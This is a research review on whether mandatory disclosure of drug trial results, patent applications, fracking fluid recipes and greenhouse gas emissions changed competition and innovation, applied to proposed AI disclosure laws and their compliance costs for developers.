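Published accounts show rivals which products are profitable, but not how to make them. Two American rules go further and require companies to disclose their research. Since 2007 drug companies have had to post the results of many clinical trials, and since late 2000 the patent office has published most patent applications 18 months after filing. Both rules are closer than any accounting rule to the proposals for mandatory disclosure of AI research.

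### What drug companies must publish

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. According to *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, Phase 1 checks safety in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in several hundred patients, and Phase 3 tries to confirm the result in up to 3,000. Only about a quarter to a third of the drugs that enter Phase 2 go further. A failed Phase 2 trial is a fair counterpart to an AI laboratory's failed training experiment because both are expensive and common, and both would interest anyone about to try something similar.

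Congress first made companies register certain trials in 1997, and the public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials whose sponsors had not registered them at the start. Competitors could then see that a trial existed, but not its results. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors to post summary results for trials in Phase 2 or later, normally within a year of completion, and set fines of $10,000 a day for noncompliance.

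Many sponsors ignored the requirement to post results. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) cites a 2011 analysis of 5,600 trials in which only 22% had posted results two years after they finished. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not publicly threaten anyone with a fine for failing to post results until April 2021. The Act also exempted trials of drugs that the FDA never approved, so a company whose drug failed could often keep the results to itself.

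A federal regulation known as the Final Rule closed that gap. It requires sponsors of trials that finished collecting their main data on or after 18 January 2017 to post results whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Sponsors must also publish the full study plan and more detail about side effects. The Final Rule therefore mainly added information about drugs that failed, since the 2007 Act had already made public a good deal about drugs that reached the market.

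### What a rival's failure is worth

When a competitor's drug fails, a company has one fewer rival, but it also has reason to doubt its own drug if the two work in the same way. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured which matters more, using Phase 2 projects from 1997 to 2014. He compared how often companies dropped a project after a competitor's failure, based on whether the two drugs treated the same disease and whether they used the same technology.

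Krieger found that companies were 23% more likely to drop a drug after a competitor's drug with the same technology failed. If the failed drug also treated the same disease, they were more than twice as likely to drop their own. When only the disease was the same, the failure made no difference on average, although companies facing little competition became less likely to quit. Krieger estimates that companies redirected more than $2 billion of research spending because of what they learned from each other's failures.

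This evidence supports the claim that secrecy causes duplication, since companies abandoned failing projects sooner when they learned of another company's failure. It does not show that a law was necessary, because many of these failures became public through company announcements and the press.

Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, tested the effect of the 2007 Act on 6,537 drug projects at 1,056 companies between 2002 and 2012. They needed to compare diseases in which the Act revealed a lot with diseases in which it revealed little. University researchers had already begun to disclose more, because the journals' registration policy, announced in 2004, applied to anyone who wanted to publish. The Act should therefore have increased disclosure most in diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials.

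Companies cut back more in diseases where they ran a larger share of the projects. For each standard deviation increase in that share, the proportion of projects suspended in a year rose by 4.9%, from about 11% to 11.5%, and the number of new projects fell by 6.5%. Before 2007, a company was less likely to suspend a project after competitors had suspended theirs, but after 2007 it was more likely to. This suggests that the details of competitors' failures had begun to influence companies more than the reduced competition did.

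The pattern is more certain than its explanation. Hsu and colleagues describe the Act as revealing both successes and failures, but it exempted drugs that never won approval, which would include most failures. The 2008 financial crisis is another possible cause. It probably does not explain the whole effect, because Hsu and colleagues compared diseases within the same year and found similar results after further checks for financial distress.

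The drop in projects did not necessarily make research worse. After the Act, the more affected companies matched their spending more closely to their investment opportunities, and their approved drugs led to fewer reports of serious harm. Hsu and colleagues estimated that patients' losses from the missing projects and gains from the safer drugs each equaled between 8% and 9% of the years of healthy life lost to the diseases concerned, though such estimates are rough.

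### More reported failures, and slower trials

Cunningham and colleagues studied the Final Rule with data on company trials from 2010 to 2019. The share of Phase 2 trials with public results two years after completion rose from 68% to 78%. It rose from 60% to 75% for failed or inconclusive trials and from 85% to 92% for successful ones. Many companies posted failures at or just after the one-year deadline, which suggests the threat of penalties prompted them.

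These figures are much higher than the 22% in the 2011 analysis, likely in part because Cunningham and colleagues used a commercial database that records when results became public, whereas the 2011 figure covers formal reporting under the Act. The mandate thus brought out information that companies had withheld, but competitors could already learn about most trials in other ways.

Company trials also became slower. The median Phase 2 trial took about 700 days to complete before the rule and about 900 days after it. The share that finished within a year fell from 20–25% to 15%. The share of Phase 1 trials that companies followed with another trial of the same drug within a year fell from almost 70% to less than 50%. Two years in, cancer trials had about eight active sites, such as hospitals, before the rule and fewer than four after it.

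A comparison of trials before and after 2017 cannot by itself show that the rule caused the delay, since trials might have become harder or more expensive at the same time. Among universities and other non-company sponsors, the share of trials with results after two years rose from about 20% to about 60%, but trials slowed very little. If paperwork had caused the delay, these trials should have slowed too. University trials differ from company trials in other ways, however, including funding.

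Cunningham and colleagues provide more direct evidence. For each cancer drug, they counted the trials of related drugs that had finished but not yet reported results. From 2017, companies used fewer sites and took longer to finish trials of drugs with a high count. Before 2017, the count made little difference. A smaller slowdown had begun in 2015 and 2016, after officials announced the rule. Companies may have been preparing for it, or trials may have been slowing already.

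### Why a company would wait

Cunningham and colleagues explain the delay with a model of two companies that can each run a trial now or later. If a trial costs $20 million and has a 30% chance of producing a drug worth $100 million, starting now is worth $10 million on average (0.3 × 100 − 20).

A rival is already testing a drug that works in a similar way. There is a 50% chance that the two drugs will succeed or fail together, and otherwise their results are independent. If the rival's drug succeeds, the company's chance of success rises from 30% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%, and its trial is worth $45 million. If the rival's drug fails, the chance falls to 15%, and the company saves $20 million by not running the trial. Since the rival succeeds 30% of the time, a company that waits for the result can expect 0.3 × 45 = $13.5 million. If the rival publishes nothing, the company's trial is worth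 $10 million.

Waiting delays the drug's launch. Suppose the delay reduces the drug's value by 20%. If the rival has a 68% chance of publishing, the rate for Phase 2 trials before the Final Rule, waiting is worth 0.8 × (0.68 × 13.5 + 0.32 × 10) = $9.9 million, and the company starts now. At 78%, the rate after the rule, waiting is worth $10.2 million, and the company waits.

If both companies wait, neither learns anything from the other. In the model, either one company goes first and the other follows, or each decides at random whether to start. Economists have studied the same problem among oil and gas drillers. Drug companies may also wait even when a rival's results would tell them nothing about their own drug, because the rival's success would take the market. Because waiting delays successful drugs for patients, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that disclosing every result is not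 always best for society.

Krieger argued that drug companies have very little incentive to wait for rivals' results, because patents, long timelines and expensive trials make drug development a race. His data end in 2014, three years before the Final Rule took effect, so both accounts may be right about their own periods. A company has more reason to wait for a rival's result when the law requires the rival to publish it within a year.

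Frontier AI developers would probably wait less, because models change every few months and they would lose more by delaying. If waiting reduced the value in the example by 30% instead of 20%, waiting would be worth only $8.9 million even at the higher rate of disclosure, and the company would start now. If a rule applied only to the leaders, smaller laboratories could wait for them to pay for the uncertain experiments, then follow the ones that worked. That would make entry cheaper, though it might leave the newcomers permanently behind.

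### Who stays silent

Kao examined whether competition makes companies more secretive, using trials that began in 2007 or later and finished by 2019. Sponsors posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov within two years for about 30% of the observations. Sponsors facing 10% more competing trials were about 3.5% less likely to report results.

That pattern might reflect differences between diseases, so Kao also looked at what happened when the FDA approved a rival's drug after a priority review, which it reserves for drugs that may be significant improvements. Companies can't predict exactly when an approval will come, so its timing should be unrelated to their own plans. The published version, *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025), reports that a rival's approval lowered a company's likelihood of reporting results by 13%, which would be a fall from an average of 30% to about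 26%.

Companies have several reasons to hide results from rivals. Merck withheld findings that its painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, partly because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Pfizer's Celebrex. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer halted existing trials of Celebrex and turned to testing its safety, which it could have done sooner had Merck published. Companies may also delay publication because published results can help a rival challenge a later patent. Kao found that competition reduced reporting for both strong and weak projects, so companies were not simply hiding bad drugs.

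*Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures*, a news item from the Rotterdam School of Management, reports Chandrika Rathee's finding that drug companies tend to post results sooner when competition intensifies. Kao, by contrast, found longer delays among companies that did report. The news item gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether the studies measured competition differently.

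Kao's result suggests that disclosure duties work worst where rivals would learn most. Her sample includes many trials from years when the FDA barely enforced the law, and Cunningham and colleagues found that reporting rose sharply after the Final Rule. If an AI law allowed redactions and carried modest fines, companies might likewise publish only what rivals did not need.

### Small and private drug companies

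Few of these studies separate firms by size, but some offer indirect evidence. Hsu and colleagues found that the companies most likely to suspend projects after a rival did were those whose own drugs had progressed least in the previous three years. They also paid more attention to failures at companies with stronger records. Among listed companies, those short of money responded more strongly to the 2007 Act. Research may therefore have shifted towards stronger and richer companies, although a weaker company that drops a hopeless drug saves money it can spend on a better one.

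Private companies responded differently. One reason for a company to stay private is that it can normally keep its affairs secret. Aghamolla and Thakor (2022), in *Do Mandatory Disclosure Requirements for Private Firms Increase the Propensity of Going Public?*, reasoned that the 2007 Act weakened this advantage because it required private companies to post trial results too. They followed 1,264 private drug companies from 2004 to 2009 and compared companies that had many projects in Phase 2 or later, which the Act covered, with companies whose projects were mostly at earlier stages.

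The rate of going public rose from 2.5% to 4.6% among the tenth of companies with the largest share of covered projects and stayed at 1.6% among the tenth with the smallest share. The increase was concentrated among companies that had disclosed little before the Act and those in crowded fields, which had the most to lose from publication. Only 53 companies in the sample went public, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but Aghamolla and Thakor found a similar response to the German accounting reform.

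Selling shares gives a small company money to stay independent, which could help it compete with larger ones. However, the companies that went public because of the Act then started fewer drug projects themselves, suspended more, and bought more late-stage projects from other firms. Aghamolla and Thakor suggest that managers of listed companies avoid risky projects because shareholders may blame them for bad luck.

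The drug studies count trials, suspensions, reports and stock market listings, mostly at companies that already existed. They do not show whether the largest companies' share of sales or research rose or fell.

### Publishing patents after 18 months

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time in exchange for publishing how it works. Until 2000, the American patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, on average 38 months after filing. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 moved publication to 18 months after filing for applications made from 29 November 2000, whether or not the office later granted the patent. Most other countries already published at 18 months.

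The change gave researchers a good test of whether earlier publication spreads knowledge. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared American patents with "twin" European patents on the same inventions, which the Act did not affect. After the Act, later patents cited the American ones more often and sooner. Overlap increased between patents in distant but related areas and decreased between very similar ones, and applicants abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues interpret this as wider use of new ideas and less duplicated research.

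*Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (Baruffaldi and Simeth, 2020) compared applications filed shortly before and after the Act took effect. Publishing a year earlier raised citations by 12%. But the extra citations came from inventors who were, on average, no farther away and slightly more likely to work on similar technology. Applicants who used specialist patent law firms, which are skilled at searching patents, increased their citations about twice as much as others. Baruffaldi and Simeth conclude that the information mostly reached people who were already looking for it and could understand it.

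If AI research followed the same pattern, publication would help the leaders' closest competitors more than newcomers from outside the field. Citations are only a rough measure of learning, though, because an inventor may read a patent without citing it, or cite one that a lawyer found.

### Small inventors and the cost of exposure

Twenty-five Nobel laureates in science and economics opposed the Act, arguing that it would weaken the protection patents gave small inventors against large multinational companies. Congress let applicants opt out of early publication if they were not seeking a patent abroad, but few did. Most may not have feared publication much, or they may have wanted foreign patents and so could not opt out.

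Valentine (2019), in *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?*, found some support for the laureates. She compared companies whose applications had usually stayed secret for more than 18 months with companies whose applications had been published sooner. After the Act, the first group cut its research spending relative to its size by 10–13% compared with the second. The largest quarter of companies in the sample did not cut back, but the smaller ones did. They also produced fewer patents per research dollar, and other inventors cited those patents less.

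Valentine also has rare evidence on concentration. After the Act, the largest companies gained market share and the smaller ones lost it. This fits the argument that publication exposes small firms to rivals better able to use the disclosed information. It also matches the European accounting evidence, in which large firms spent more on innovation while fewer small firms innovated.

The dot-com collapse came at almost the same time as the Act, which makes Valentine's results harder to interpret. She found the same pattern after excluding high-technology companies and when she compared American firms with European ones. Her sample included only companies that had applied for patents in several years before the Act, so it contains no new entrants. Its smaller companies were established firms outside the largest quarter, and may have had little in common with the lone inventors the laureates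 had in mind.

Small companies filed more patents abroad, and firms of every size asked the patent office to publish more of their applications before 18 months had passed. Valentine suggests that they wanted to attract buyers for licences. Patents partly solve Arrow's problem that a buyer cannot judge an idea without seeing it, because they let the owner show the idea without giving it away.

Hegde and colleagues, by contrast, found that companies exposed to longer delays before patents were granted increased their research spending after the Act, by 4% for each standard deviation of exposure. They treat the Act as a source of news about related technologies. Valentine classified companies by how long their own applications had stayed secret, so her comparison may mainly reflect the effect of revealing their own work. Her later article with Kim also found losses among companies whose own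 work the Act exposed. Companies probably both gained from others' disclosures and lost from their own, but it is unclear from these studies which effect was larger for research as a whole.

### Protection in return for publication

A company that publishes a patent application usually gets a patent in return. Only about 4% of the applications in Valentine's sample were abandoned after the Act. In most other cases, competitors could read the invention but could not use it without permission until the patent expired. Drug companies have similar protection. They usually patent a drug before testing it in people, and the FDA typically gives an approved drug at least five years of exclusive rights. A competitor that reads the trial results can avoid the same mistake or test a related compound, but it cannot simply sell the same drug.

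The AI laws give companies no exclusive right in return for disclosure, but they let companies redact trade secrets, which keeps the research from rivals. If a future law required a developer to publish its training methods in full, competitors could use them immediately. The companies Valentine studied cut their research spending even though patents protected their inventions, so an AI developer without that protection might cut more. It would still have its computing power, data and customers, which might protect it better from small firms than from other large ones.

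Publication without exclusive rights would also help newcomers more, since they could adopt a method instead of inventing around it. The patent evidence may therefore understate both what the leaders would lose and what other firms would gain.

Developers might respond to mandatory disclosure by patenting their methods where they could. American law lets inventors file up to a year after disclosure. A newcomer would then need a licence to use those methods, and the leading developers would decide whether to sell one.

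## Evidence from environmental reporting

The closest precedent for a law that would make AI developers publish their training methods is probably Pennsylvania's rule that gas companies publish the chemicals they used in fracking, which means pumping fluid into a well at high pressure to crack the rock and release the gas. The rule was meant to tell the public what might leak into the water. But the choice of chemicals also affects how much gas a well produces, so the rule exposed recipes that companies had kept secret. Drug companies and patent applicants usually get exclusive rights to what they reveal, but the gas companies did not.

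### Why the recipes were worth hiding

Fracking fluid is mostly water and sand, with chemicals making up only 2–3% of a typical mixture. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Viewing?*, explain that the chemicals usually cost little compared with the whole operation but may greatly affect a well's cost and output. An additive that lets a company pump faster may, for example, make the fluid worse at carrying sand into the cracks, so companies look for good mixtures by trial and error.

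Companies did not patent these mixtures, probably because a rival could alter one slightly and avoid the patent. In an older survey that Fetter and colleagues cite, research managers in the petroleum industry considered secrecy effective for protecting 57% of their new processes, and patents for only 37%.

By 2015, 18 American states required companies to disclose their fracking chemicals. Pennsylvania required them to report the name and concentration of each chemical in each well, with an exemption for trade secrets. Competitors could already find out how much gas each well produced, so the rule let them match a well's disclosed chemicals to its output.

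### Seeing the recipes before rivals could

Researchers who study a disclosure rule usually cannot see what companies withheld before it. They could in Pennsylvania, because fracking companies had to report their chemicals to the state's environmental department from February 2011, when the reports were still hard for the public to access. The department's online system was sometimes more than 18 months behind. Anyone who wanted the paper copies had to book an appointment three or four weeks ahead and could read about 25 documents a day. In April 2012 the state moved the reports to FracFocus, a public website.

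Fetter and colleagues recovered the earlier reports, partly through right-to-know requests, and assistants spent about 1,800 hours typing them in. The final data cover 4,862 wells fracked between 2010 and 2015.

Upload delays provided a second comparison. Even after April 2012, the typical company took 49 days to post a well's recipe, so a rival fracking a well on day 30 could not have seen it, but one fracking on day 60 could. If companies were copying, new wells should have come to resemble only the visible recipes, whereas an industry-wide drift towards the same mixture would have made them resemble the hidden ones just as much.

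Fetter and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair of wells from 0 (no chemicals in common) to 1 (identical mixtures). If 80% of well A's mixture consists of chemicals that well B also uses, and 50% of B's consists of chemicals that A uses, the score is (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 + 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.44.

### Copying the right companies

When different companies fracked two wells, the similarity score for the wells' recipes was about 0.2 lower than when the same company fracked both. If the later company could see the earlier recipe, the score was about 0.01 higher, which closed only 5–7% of the gap. This small convergence is uncertain, because visible recipes were slightly less similar than hidden ones when Fetter and colleagues looked only at wells whose fracking contractors they could identify.

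The evidence that published recipes were useful is stronger. Fetter and colleagues measured how closely each well's mixture matched the recent mixtures of other companies, giving more weight to companies with more productive wells. Wells whose mixtures resembled the visible recipes of companies with productive wells produced more gas, but resembling hidden recipes made no detectable difference. For an otherwise average well operated by the company Hunt in the north-east of the state, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on this measure raised predicted output from 403,000 to 520,000 cubic feet per foot of well over six months. Hunt could expect a smaller gain from a similar move in the volume of fluid it pumped.

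Better rock could explain some of this. When Fetter and colleagues used a finer measure of how much gas lay under each well, the estimated benefit fell by about two-fifths.

Recipes also spread without disclosure. Companies hire contractors to do the fracking, and two companies that used the same contractor had mixtures that were about 0.1 more similar, roughly ten times the effect of publication. But contractors do not seem to explain the benefit of visible recipes, because it was just as large among companies with at least 50 wells, which probably design more of their own fluids.

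### Fewer experiments, for unclear reasons

To count experiments, Fetter and colleagues compared each well's mixture with those of the previous 1,000 wells and sorted similar mixtures into groups. They called a mixture experimental if it fitted no group. The share of wells with experimental mixtures fell from 6.6% before April 2012 to 3.8% afterwards.

They also divided the operators into four groups by productivity. The table shows how often each group experimented and what percentage of other companies' wells followed its experiments.

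| Operators, by productivity | Experimental wells, before | Experimental wells, after | Other companies' wells that followed, before | Other companies' wells that followed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 7.4% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second quarter | 4.9% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Third quarter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.18% | 0.56% |
| Highest quarter | 10.3% | 3.5% | 0.06% | 0.64% |

After disclosure, the best fracking operators experimented about a third as often as before, and rivals followed their experiments about ten times as often. (The widely quoted fall from 15% to 5.7% in NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019) comes from an earlier version of the study.) Fetter and colleagues conclude that the best companies had less reason to experiment once they could not keep the benefits to themselves.

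The table only partly supports that explanation. The least productive companies cut their experiments nearly as much as the most productive ones (6.4 percentage points against 6.8), although nobody copied them. Perhaps they stopped experimenting because they could now copy others. Companies in the third productivity quartile experimented slightly more, even though rivals copied them more too. The comparison also uses only seven months of data from before the rule, during which the best operators ran 11 experiments.

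Pennsylvania's operators introduced 96 new chemicals in 2012 and 34 in 2014, but the technology was also maturing, so companies might have experimented less even without the disclosure rule. Fetter and colleagues had no similar state without a rule for comparison, so the evidence that disclosure caused the fall in experiments is weaker than the evidence that it caused the gains from copying.

### A narrower gap and slower progress

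Fetter and colleagues did not measure market shares or how many new companies entered the industry. Their sample included 35 operators in 2011 and 32 in 2014, so it shows no influx of new companies. Copying helped existing companies more than it helped new ones enter.

Disclosure also did not bring the weaker companies level with the stronger ones. An otherwise average Hunt well produced about 520,000 cubic feet per foot if it closely matched good visible recipes. A similar Chesapeake well produced more than a million even if it matched them poorly. The recipe was only part of what made Chesapeake productive.

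A disclosure rule can narrow the gap between companies and still slow the industry down. Suppose a leader produces 100 units a year and three rivals produce 60 each. Without disclosure, the leader raises its annual output by 6 units each year and each rival by 3. With disclosure, each rival jumps to 80 at once, but the leader experiments less, so every company gains only 2 units a year. The industry produces more with disclosure for about the first eight and a half years (380 units against 355 after five years) and less after that (460 against 505 after fifteen). The leader's share of output is smaller with disclosure throughout.

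In this example, disclosure disperses sales for good, but at a growing cost to progress.

Research may even have become more concentrated. The more productive half of Pennsylvania's operators ran 17 of the 38 experiments before the rule and 68 of the 82 after it. They were fracking a larger share of the wells by then, which explains some of the change. Still, the pattern resembles the European accounting evidence, where more firms competed but fewer of them innovated.

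### What companies kept secret

Fracking rules protect trade secrets much as the AI laws do. A company can withhold a chemical's identity but must usually still report the quantity. Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2023), in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids and their potential*, found that 83% of FracFocus reports from 2014 to 2022 withheld at least one ingredient, and that the yearly share rose from 79.3% to 87.5%. Most reports that withheld anything still identified most of their ingredients.

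Companies had a good deal of discretion over what to call a secret, and few states checked. Suppliers such as Halliburton decide which of their chemicals are trade secrets, but the well's operator files the report, often without knowing exactly what the supplier sold it.

A company that adapts another firm's AI model could have the same difficulty. It can't disclose how the original developer trained the model if the developer never told it.

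The exemptions made the reports less useful for their original purpose, because scientists cannot test whether a chemical is toxic, or look for it in drinking water, if they do not know what it is. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2021), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied 14 states and found that after disclosure rules began, concentrations of salts associated with fracking fell in rivers and streams by 4% to 17%, depending on the salt. Water quality improved more in states that allowed fewer trade-secret exemptions and required faster reporting.

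Most of the improvement came from cleaner wells, but companies also opened about 3.5% fewer wells in each area. That figure counts wells, so it does not show whether any company left the industry or decided not to enter.

Regulators tried to make secrecy less necessary by letting companies list all their chemicals separately from the products that contained them, so that readers would learn what was in the fluid but not which supplier's product contained it. Underhill and colleagues cite an earlier study by Trickey and others, which found that this helped at first. In the new format, 76% of reports withheld something, compared with 93% of ordinary reports. By the end of 2018 the figures were 88% and 85%, so the new format no longer helped.

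California went further with a 2014 law that largely stopped companies from withholding the identities of chemicals. Only 8 of the state's 2,253 reports over the period withheld any, so lawmakers can get nearly complete disclosure if they require it. But California had far fewer reports than Texas, which had more than 63,000, and Underhill and colleagues did not test whether California's rule had discouraged any fracking.

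Companies seem to have kept their more valuable ingredients hidden. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite (2025), in *Keeping Invention Confidential*, looked at states that made companies justify their claims to secrecy, and found that wells with secret ingredients were more productive on average. This does not prove the ingredients were responsible, since better companies may use more of them. But when a federal law strengthened trade-secret protection in 2016, the share of wells with a secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points in states where protection had been weaker. Companies also began using more secret ingredients that were new to them. Cunningham and Kapacinskaite found little sign that companies used the exemption to hide toxic chemicals.

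The exemption raises another doubt about the fall in experiments in Pennsylvania, because Fetter and colleagues could identify only the chemicals that companies disclosed. If companies responded to the rule by claiming the exemption for their newest ingredients, some experiments would have continued without appearing in the data.

In Pennsylvania, companies withheld some information from 73% of reports, but others still learned useful things from the information that was disclosed. Partial disclosure can therefore help competitors, although it probably lets leading companies keep their most valuable discoveries secret.

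### Reporting results

Most environmental reporting reveals how much a factory pollutes, not how it makes its products. The best-known American example is the Toxics Release Inventory, in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes factories' releases of toxic chemicals. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, notes that many researchers credit the inventory with a dramatic fall in toxic emissions, and that journalists and environmental campaigners focused on the worst performers. Public embarrassment can reduce pollution even if no one learns how the cleaner factories keep their emissions low.

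Tomar studied a newer scheme, the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. From 2010 it required more than 6,200 industrial sites, which produced about half of American emissions, to measure their greenhouse gases. The EPA first published the figures in January 2012. Tomar compared American factories with Canadian ones, which had been reporting their emissions since 2004 and so saw no similar change in 2012. He left out power stations because they already faced detailed reporting requirements.

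After publication, American factories cut their emissions by 7.9% relative to Canadian ones. Emissions per unit of output fell by a similar amount, so the factories had not simply produced less. Tomar also estimated American factories' emissions for 2008 and 2009, and found no significant fall when the factories began measuring their emissions and reporting them privately to the EPA, before the figures became public.

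Factories seem to have used the figures to compare themselves with competitors. During 2012 they could see each other's emissions for 2010, but not yet for 2011. Factories that had emitted more carbon per unit of output than their local rivals in 2010 made larger cuts in 2012. The more recent 2011 figures did not predict the cuts, although they should have predicted them better than the 2010 figures if dirty factories had just been drifting back towards the average.

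Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The spread of emissions within each industry narrowed by 20–31%. Factories whose owners often looked up rivals' financial filings cut their emissions by about 7% more than others. Owners chose whether to look up these filings, so the companies that did so often may differ in other ways too.

Companies may have had reasons to cut emissions besides knowing that they lagged. Factories in states whose senators supported climate laws cut emissions by about 5% more, which suggests that some companies were worried about future regulation. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors or customers.

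He also found that companies subject to the scheme increased their capital spending by 2.5% of their assets relative to Canadian companies, while their gross profit margins did not change significantly. The margins are the study's closest measure of competition, and they give no sign that publishing emissions eroded companies' profits. The study does not measure market shares or the entry of new companies.

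The scheme did reveal a few methods, because factories had to report each boiler or furnace, the fuel it burned and how much it emitted. After publication, the average factory's methods of burning fuel became about 6% more like those of its cleaner rivals and about 3% less like those of its dirtier ones. Tomar could not tell whether factories copied what they saw or only learned that they were behind and then looked for solutions. He had no Canadian figures for this test, so this result is weaker evidence than the fall in emissions.

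Companies objected most to this kind of detail. When the EPA proposed the scheme, it received 766 letters about its reporting rules for fuel burning. Most came from manufacturers, who argued that they should have to report only a total for each site because finer detail would be costly to report and commercially sensitive. This fits the prediction that companies will resist hardest when competitors could use the information.

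### Keeping the cost down for small firms

The greenhouse gas scheme shows one way to keep a reporting rule from costing small firms as much as large ones. Most kinds of site had to report only if they emitted at least 25,000 tons a year, about as much as the emissions from the energy use of 2,200 homes. Sites near the limit could use a simple calculation based on what they consumed to show that they fell below it.

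For sites that had to report, the measurement method depended on size. A small boiler's operator could estimate emissions by multiplying the weight of fuel by a standard factor. The largest units needed equipment that measured emissions continuously, at a fixed cost of $25,000–75,000. Companies certified their own reports, so they didn't have to pay an outside auditor.

An AI law could do the same by requiring a short standard set of test results from small developers and expensive evaluations only from large ones. That would be more gradual than the $500 million cutoff in current American laws.

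After complaints about cost, the European Union narrowed its sustainability reporting directive, which requires companies to report on their environmental and social effects. In 2025 and 2026 it sharply raised the directive's size thresholds, leaving the duty mainly with large firms. This spares smaller companies the expense, but it also removes their figures from public view. The factories in Tomar's study compared themselves with similar local competitors, so a medium-sized manufacturer may learn less from a multinational's report than from a similar firm's.

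The EU's retreat suggests that a broad disclosure rule may not stay broad once companies have to pay to comply. That makes it less likely that an AI law will lose its exemption for small firms, which some commentators on California's law expect to happen, though an AI accident could easily change the politics.

### Results and methods

Published results show a company when it is behind, as they did for the factories in Tomar's study, and if methods are published too, the company can learn how to catch up, as some of Pennsylvania's gas companies did.

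The distinction also helps explain what companies choose to hide. A rival can often learn how good a product is by buying one, but it cannot easily see how the company made it. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) found that when American states strengthened trade-secret law, patenting fell disproportionately for processes, which are harder for outsiders to observe than products. Companies that could better protect a method as a secret were less willing to publish it, even in return for a patent's exclusive rights.

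The safety reports that AI laws require mostly describe results, such as what a developer's risk assessments found. If they affect competitors as emissions reports did, a laboratory that learns its safeguards are weaker than a rival's may improve them, but it will not learn how to train a more capable model. A report that explained how a safeguard works would reveal a method, unless the developer redacted it as a trade secret. The fracking evidence is therefore more relevant to proposals to publish AI research than to current laws. Anyone can test a released model, just as gas companies could look up the output of a rival's well, so if developers also had to publish their training methods, competitors could tell which ones were worth copying.

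## What the AI disclosure laws cost, and who pays

Compulsory audits kept some small firms out of European markets, so the cost of complying with AI disclosure laws could matter even if rivals learn nothing from the disclosures. That cost would protect incumbents only if it were large, about the same for firms of every size, and imposed on newcomers too. The estimates below are rough but show the order of magnitude.

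### What compliance costs a large developer

The cost estimates California's legislators received for SB 53 covered the state's own spending. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. If the law covers five to eight companies, as Brookings estimated, the state would spend $250,000 to $400,000 a year on each. The department's estimate seems to date from an earlier version of the bill, because it includes the cost of reviewing incident reports that the final law sends to the Office of Emergency Services.

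Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several leading language models to read New York's RAISE bill and estimate how many hours of work it would require of developers. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. That version of the bill required outside audits, which the final law does not. At an assumed $500 an hour, a rate that allows for a lot of lawyers' time, the work would cost $0.5 million to $1.4 million in the first year and $140,000 to $800,000 a year afterwards.

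Language models are an odd source for such figures. Rinehart had used them before, in an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute of a proposed federal rule that would have required AI developers to report to the government. The official estimate of the time needed to comply was 333 hours. Estimates from three models were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours, and Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate the cost. But one of the three estimates was below the official figure and another was only 14% above it.

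The larger problem is that 2,810 hours is less than a year and a half of one person's time, which cannot include much testing. A company that has never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would need specialists to do it. The table therefore adds a deliberately high estimate of $10 million a year, enough for 20 people at $500,000 each. It compares both sums with the revenue of a developer that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, with Anthropic's revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026 (calculated from Sacra's figures), and with the cost of training a model.

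| Compliance cost as a share of | Rinehart's highest estimate, $1.4 million | High assumption, $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $500 million | 0.28% | 2% |
| Revenue of $35 billion | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| A $300 million training programme | 0.47% | 3.3% |
| A $1 billion training programme | 0.14% | 1% |

As a share of revenue, the smaller developer pays 70 times as much as the larger one, so critics are right that the burden falls more heavily on smaller companies. But even a cost of 2% of revenue would rarely decide whether a company enters the market, and newcomers do not owe it until their revenue exceeds $500 million.

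Training costs far exceed compliance costs and are rising quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts training programmes for this year's leading models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027, though these figures come partly from a consultancy. It also cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a newcomer that fell two weeks behind schedule on a $300 million run would pay about $10 million more, which is about the cost of a year of compliance on the high assumption.

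*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much larger estimate, that complying with the EU's AI Act could take up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) also gives 17%, as an industry estimate for AI systems in general. On a $300 million training programme, that would be $51 million. The estimate the paper cites dates from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models, so it does not measure the cost to frontier developers. A cost that was always 17% would also be proportionally the same for large and small firms, and incumbents gain only from costs that do not grow with size.

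### Which companies pay it

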